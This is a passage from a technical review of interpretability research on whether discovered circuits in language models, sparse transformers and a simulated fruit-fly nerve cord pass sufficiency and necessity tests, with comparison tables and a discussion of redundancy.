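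| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | 5 | same performance | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversal (compiled) | 11 | same performance | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 6 | 3% | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 24 | 10% | fail | fail | unclear |
| Greater-than | about 235 | 7% | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | 963 | 24% | fail | fail | fail |

In the main results, the docstring circuit counts as minimal, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its edges matter significantly.

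None of the four circuits from trained models passed both the equivalence and independence tests. This result is less bad than it sounds, because neither test measures quite the same thing as the sufficiency and necessity scores. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the model scores higher, but not by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail completely.

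The independence test can wrongly pass or wrongly fail a circuit. If the rest of the model still did the task equally well on every input, its score would be constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the circuit would pass even though it wasn't necessary. If the rest of the model did very badly, but slightly less badly on easy inputs, the circuit could fail even though removing it had ended the behaviour.

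The induction circuit's pass is also weak evidence. A circuit passes when the test detects no relationship, and relationships are hard to detect in a small sample, which here was 40 passages of text. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure.

They also ran looser tests that compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. So these circuits contain parts that matter, even though they fail the strict tests.

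But on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, giving a necessity score above 1. Ablating more components can therefore do less harm. This happened when the ablated components' values were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, but not when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit, especially when corrupted prompts are used.

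These two circuits were also not minimal, so however necessary they were, neither is an example of a minimal sufficient circuit that is also necessary. The greater-than circuit could lose about half its edges, and the indirect object circuit about a fifth, with little change in faithfulness.

### Sufficient for one behaviour, necessary for another

Chang and Bergen describe their bigram subnetworks as both necessary and sufficient for basic next-token prediction. A bigram prediction uses only the current token, so "York" has the same probability after "New" regardless of the earlier text.

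They found the subnetworks by training a mask over individual weights to reproduce bigram probabilities, setting the removed weights to zero. They always kept the normalisation parameters and the embeddings, which convert tokens to and from the model's internal representations.

They then compared surprisals. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it, so unexpected tokens have high surprisal. In Pythia 1B, 0.17 per cent of the non-embedding weights, fewer than two million, produced surprisals that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model. The best subnetworks in the eight models they tested reached correlations of 0.961 to 0.987. Beyond about 10 million weights, the correlation stopped improving, whatever the size of the full model.

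These are good sufficiency results, but they are for a simpler behaviour that Chang and Bergen chose in advance, not one that the full model displays. Pythia 1B also uses the rest of the context, so its own surprisals have a correlation of only 0.632 with the bigram model's.

The subnetwork is sufficient for bigram prediction, but the necessity result concerns a different behaviour. Ablating the subnetwork makes the model's ordinary next-token predictions drastically worse, so it is necessary for good prediction. It can't make good predictions alone, because it has no access to most of the information they depend on.

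The subnetwork may also be necessary for bigram prediction, because a model that can no longer predict text will probably not match a bigram model. But any ablation that broke the model would support the same conclusion. Most of the subnetwork's weights are in MLPs, concentrated most heavily in the first layer, and damage there can spread to all later layers.

The ablation does help with another problem, which is that training the switches can produce a bigram predictor from weights that were never trained to predict bigrams. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high bigram correlations in untrained models, particularly when they gave those models trained embeddings.

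They reply that the correlations are lower in untrained models, and that the subnetworks in trained models reproduce a sharp change in the full model's first layer, where activations shift from representing the current token towards representing the next one. The damage from ablation is further evidence that the subnetwork is part of the trained model's normal processing, but it does not show that the model uses exactly those weights to make bigram predictions.

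### A small necessary core in a large circuit

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* studies a single behaviour, but the necessary set and the sufficient circuit differ greatly in size. The inputs are pairs of sentence openings such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". The first is likely to continue with a person, and the second with a thing or event. The score is the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people, minus the average logit of a similar number of other nouns.

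The animacy study ranked each model's edges by estimated importance and took the fewest top-ranked edges that gave a faithfulness of at least 0.85. It then ablated edges from the top of the same ranking. The necessity scores below are 1 minus the faithfulness left after ablating the top 20 edges.

| Model | Edges in sufficient circuit | Sufficiency | Necessity of top 20 edges | Size of circuit relative to core |
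| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.862 | 0.986 | 67 times |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.921 | 0.969 | 840 times |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.879 | 0.944 | 250 times |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.856 | 0.985 | 601 times |

The controls for the core are unusually thorough. The researchers ablated the edges ranked 21 to 200 in consecutive groups of 20, then ablated 100 random sets of 20 edges from the same range. Even the most damaging of these ablations left a faithfulness of 0.58 in Qwen and about 0.7 in the other models. The core is therefore necessary, but it may not be minimal. Every control left the top 20 edges intact, so one or two of them could account for most of the damage from ablating the core.

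The study also checks directly whether the core is a blocking set. The researchers removed only the 20 core edges and searched the remaining edges, which included nearly all of the original sufficient circuit. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness between 0.016 and 0.056, depending on the model. They therefore found no sufficient circuit that avoids the core, but they acknowledge that a different search objective might reveal one.

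A circuit can be both sufficient and necessary here despite the difference in size. If the test is monotone, every sufficient circuit already contains at least one core edge, so adding the rest of the core, at most 19 edges to a circuit of thousands, makes it necessary.

The core is probably small because the two openings in a pair differ only in the verb. To choose the right kind of noun, a model has to pass on information about the verb. The edge from the input to the first MLP ranks among the most important in all four models, but the first MLP contributes little directly to the final choice, and most of the direct contribution comes from later MLPs. Cutting a few early edges can therefore cut off the input to the whole computation, while reproducing the behaviour requires many more edges downstream.

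This also limits what we can conclude about animacy from the necessity result. The same early edges might be necessary for any task that depends on the verb. The controls compare different edges on one task, so they cannot show whether the core is specific to that task.

The sufficiency results have limits too. The researchers measured sufficiency by denoising, the looser of the two tests, and evaluated circuits only on pairs the full model handled correctly, about 45 to 50 per cent of the total. When they changed both the sentences and the set of possible answers, the circuits' accuracy was 5 to 52 per cent, compared with 84 to 94 per cent for the full models. The circuits are sufficient for a particular set of prompts, so *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* declines to call any of them *the* circuit for animacy.

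### Three neurons in a simulated fly

*ApproxBrain* examines a much smaller mechanism in a simulation of 4,604 neurons from a fruit fly's nerve cord. The simulation is based on a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. Stimulating one simulated neuron makes the motor neurons oscillate in a rhythm that resembles walking.

The simulation came with a published circuit of 148 neurons. Of these, 145 are the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, which the search could not remove because they are the input and output of the task. The finding is therefore the other three neurons, which have the index numbers 277, 617 and 1167.

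*ApproxBrain* reports tests of this circuit with 32 random settings of the simulation's parameters. The circuit kept the rhythm going in all 32. Its average loss was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a worst case of 0.332. Removing any one of the three neurons stopped the rhythm every time and raised the average loss to 0.912, which is as bad as removing all three.

The researchers also tried random circuits of 221 neurons, all including the fixed 145. Those that contained the three neurons worked, and those that omitted all three failed. Replacing one of the three with its partner of the same type on the other side of the body also failed.

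This is good evidence that the circuit is minimal, at least if the fixed neurons must stay, but it does not yet show that the circuit is necessary. Deleting a neuron from a small circuit shows only whether that circuit can work without it. In the whole network, another neuron might take over. *ApproxBrain* does not claim that the discarded neurons are unnecessary, or treat any sufficient circuit in the simulation as evidence of what an animal needs.

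Its measurements of interaction nonetheless suggest an answer for the simulation. If D is the loss caused by a removal, the interaction between neurons i and j is

D(both removed) − D(i removed) − D(j removed)

The interaction between 277 and 617 is −0.89. The natural explanation is that removing either one already destroys the rhythm, so the sum is roughly 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9. For pairs that include 1167, the interaction is only −0.06 to −0.10, so if 277 and 617 are each essential, removing 1167 alone must weaken the rhythm by less than about 0.1. These inferences assume that the removals started from the whole network, as the comparison with random pairs elsewhere in the network implies. The researchers also want the magnitudes independently reproduced before anyone relies on them.

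On this reading, the circuit is necessary because it contains neurons 277 and 617, while neuron 1167 has a substitute. The study identifies one candidate substitute, neuron 86. The circuit with 86 in place of 1167 has an average loss of 0.078, so it passes only at the looser tolerance of 0.10. The simulation therefore resembles the three-head network, where 277 and 617 correspond to D, and 1167 and 86 correspond to the alternatives.

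The fixed neurons also need to be tested alone. In a different simulation of 2,488 neurons, the fixed input and motor neurons alone reproduced 94.9 per cent of the full response, so adding almost any neurons to them would have produced a "sufficient" circuit. In the walking simulation, the fixed neurons alone never produced the rhythm. Language-model studies that leave embeddings or MLPs running need the same check.

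### Networks trained to have few connections

All these studies examined existing networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new ones on Python code. After each training step, they set most weights to zero, keeping only the largest in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This makes a network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

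The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they trained switches to find the smallest set of nodes with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced the value of each ablated node with its average over the training data.

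**Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller** than those in a dense model (one without the restriction on its weights) that performed equally well on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

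Gao and colleagues also ablated the circuits and left the rest of the network intact. They plot the resulting task loss and describe the damage as severe. Removing larger circuits did only slightly more damage than removing smaller ones, so even the small circuits contained most of what the model needed for the task. Of the results on language models, this comes closest to a minimal sufficient circuit that is also necessary.

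The two tests remove slightly different things, though. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Ablating the components cuts all 41, so some of the damage could come from connections outside the circuit.

The sufficiency test also has a gap, because it requires the circuit to do well on the task but not to match the full model's output. A circuit could therefore pass by doing the task in a way that the intact model does not. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the circuit's final logits after pruning, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

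A reply on LessWrong, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Passing both tests cannot settle this dispute, because the tests can show that some nodes are able to do a task on their own and that the model fails without them, but the nodes might still work differently when the rest of the model is running.

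Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by stricter standards. In early experiments, replacing the ablated nodes with values from random training examples was a much harder test than replacing them with averages. They still prefer averages to values from a corrupted prompt, because those values preserve whatever the two prompts share. In one task, both prompts in a pair contain the same variable name, so a search could discard the nodes that copy it without lowering the circuit's measured performance.

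Their best answer to the charge of unfaithfulness comes from an experiment on another circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket when it needs two. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An artefact of pruning would be unlikely to predict an error in the unpruned model, so this circuit at least seems to capture something the full model really does.

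In a later study of these models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each individual weight matters. They then applied something like the two tests to each rule. A rule passed if restoring the ablated weight only where the rule applied recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered little.

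On new text, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model had a simple rule that passed reliably, compared with 0.4 per cent in the dense Pythia-70M. In a closer comparison between two models with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6 per cent for the sparse model and 1.5 per cent for the dense one. Sparsity evidently helps, but most non-zero weights still had no simple rule that passed. Ablating a circuit may therefore disturb other functions that its weights serve.

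*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives separate scores for sufficiency and necessity in another sparse model. It uses a search that ablates neurons to find circuits for 16 short story prompts. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits had a sufficiency of at least 0.95. Ablating the circuit cut the right word's probability to a fifth or less of its original value in 11 cases, and to 12 per cent in the median case. In a control on one prompt, ablating 11 random neurons left 99.8 per cent of the probability.

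At least nine of the 16 circuits must have passed both tests, since only two failed on sufficiency and five on necessity. However, each circuit explains the model's behavior on just one prompt, and a circuit for a whole class of prompts might have to be much larger.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Sufficient circuit | Running it alone | Ablation | What the case shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
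| Induction (Shi and colleagues) | 6 edges | beats the model on 3% of inputs | no detectable link between the rest's score and the model's | neither property is clear |
| Bigrams in Pythia 1B (Chang and Bergen) | 0.17% of weights | correlation of 0.959 with bigrams | ordinary prediction gets much worse | sufficient and necessary for different behaviours |
| Animacy in GPT-2 small (*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*) | 1,342 edges | faithfulness of 0.862 | 20 edges reduce faithfulness to 0.014 | a small necessary set inside a larger circuit that is both |
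| Simulated walking (*ApproxBrain*) | 148 neurons, 145 of them fixed | average loss of 0.017 | removing 277 or 617 probably ends the rhythm | probably a minimal sufficient circuit that is necessary |
| Python tasks (Gao and colleagues) | 9 edges for quotation marks | nearly perfect | severe damage to the task | a small circuit that is both, close to minimal |
| Story prompts (*Sparse Transformer*) | 20 neurons | average sufficiency of 1.01 | median probability falls to 12% | 9 to 11 of 16 circuits are both |

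The animacy circuit is the clearest example of a larger circuit that passes both tests. The copying circuits in the Pythia models, which contain 3 to 31 per cent of each model's edges, also pass both. The researchers did not show that any of these circuits was minimal. The strongest candidates for a minimal sufficient circuit that is also necessary come from the fly simulation and the sparse transformers, where the mechanisms are small enough to examine piece by piece.

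No circuit seems to be both minimally sufficient and minimally necessary. The animacy circuit contains a necessary set of 20 edges, and in the fly simulation neuron 277 is probably a necessary set by itself. This is to be expected when a behaviour depends on a chain of steps, since blocking one step is enough to stop it.

By contrast, when the name movers for indirect object identification fail, other heads take over. Together, these cases suggest that the difficulty of passing both tests varies with how much redundancy a behaviour has. A single low necessity score from GPT-2 does not show that every circuit would score low.

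### Does sparse training remove the conflict?

Sparse training could remove the conflict by eliminating spare copies. If a network had only one minimal sufficient circuit for a task, that circuit would be necessary without any additions. A limit on non-zero weights should push training toward a single circuit, because a network that uses weights for a spare copy has fewer left for everything else.

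The 16-fold reduction in the size of sufficient circuits does not show that the sparse model has fewer spare copies, because circuits can also shrink when each concept occupies fewer neurons. A better test would be to remove equally sufficient circuits from a sparse model and a dense one, and compare how much of the behaviour survives in each.

Some redundancy remains. In the bracket-counting model, attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same channel of the residual stream. One head in layer 3 repeats layer 2's calculation, and another copies layer 2's result. Setting the layer 3 signal to zero raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal raised the loss by 0.0007, so over 80 per cent of layer 3's contribution was available from layer 2.

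Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by dropping layer 3 from their description and strengthening the signal from layer 2. The simplified circuit is easier to understand and still sufficient. But ablating only that circuit would leave the repeated calculation running in layer 3, so it may be less necessary than the circuit that pruning found.

*Sparse Transformer* reports the same pattern across prompts, with sufficiency leveling off at a smaller circuit size than necessity. For words such as "mirror" and "read", a small circuit reproduces the prediction, but the model keeps much of the word's probability without that circuit. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce the conflict between the two tests, often to the point where 20 neurons can pass both, but it does not eliminate the conflict.

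Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models to reach the frontier. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried that change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. This shows that the signal can influence the dense model's answer, but a claim of necessity would also require showing that the dense model has no other way to reach the same answer.
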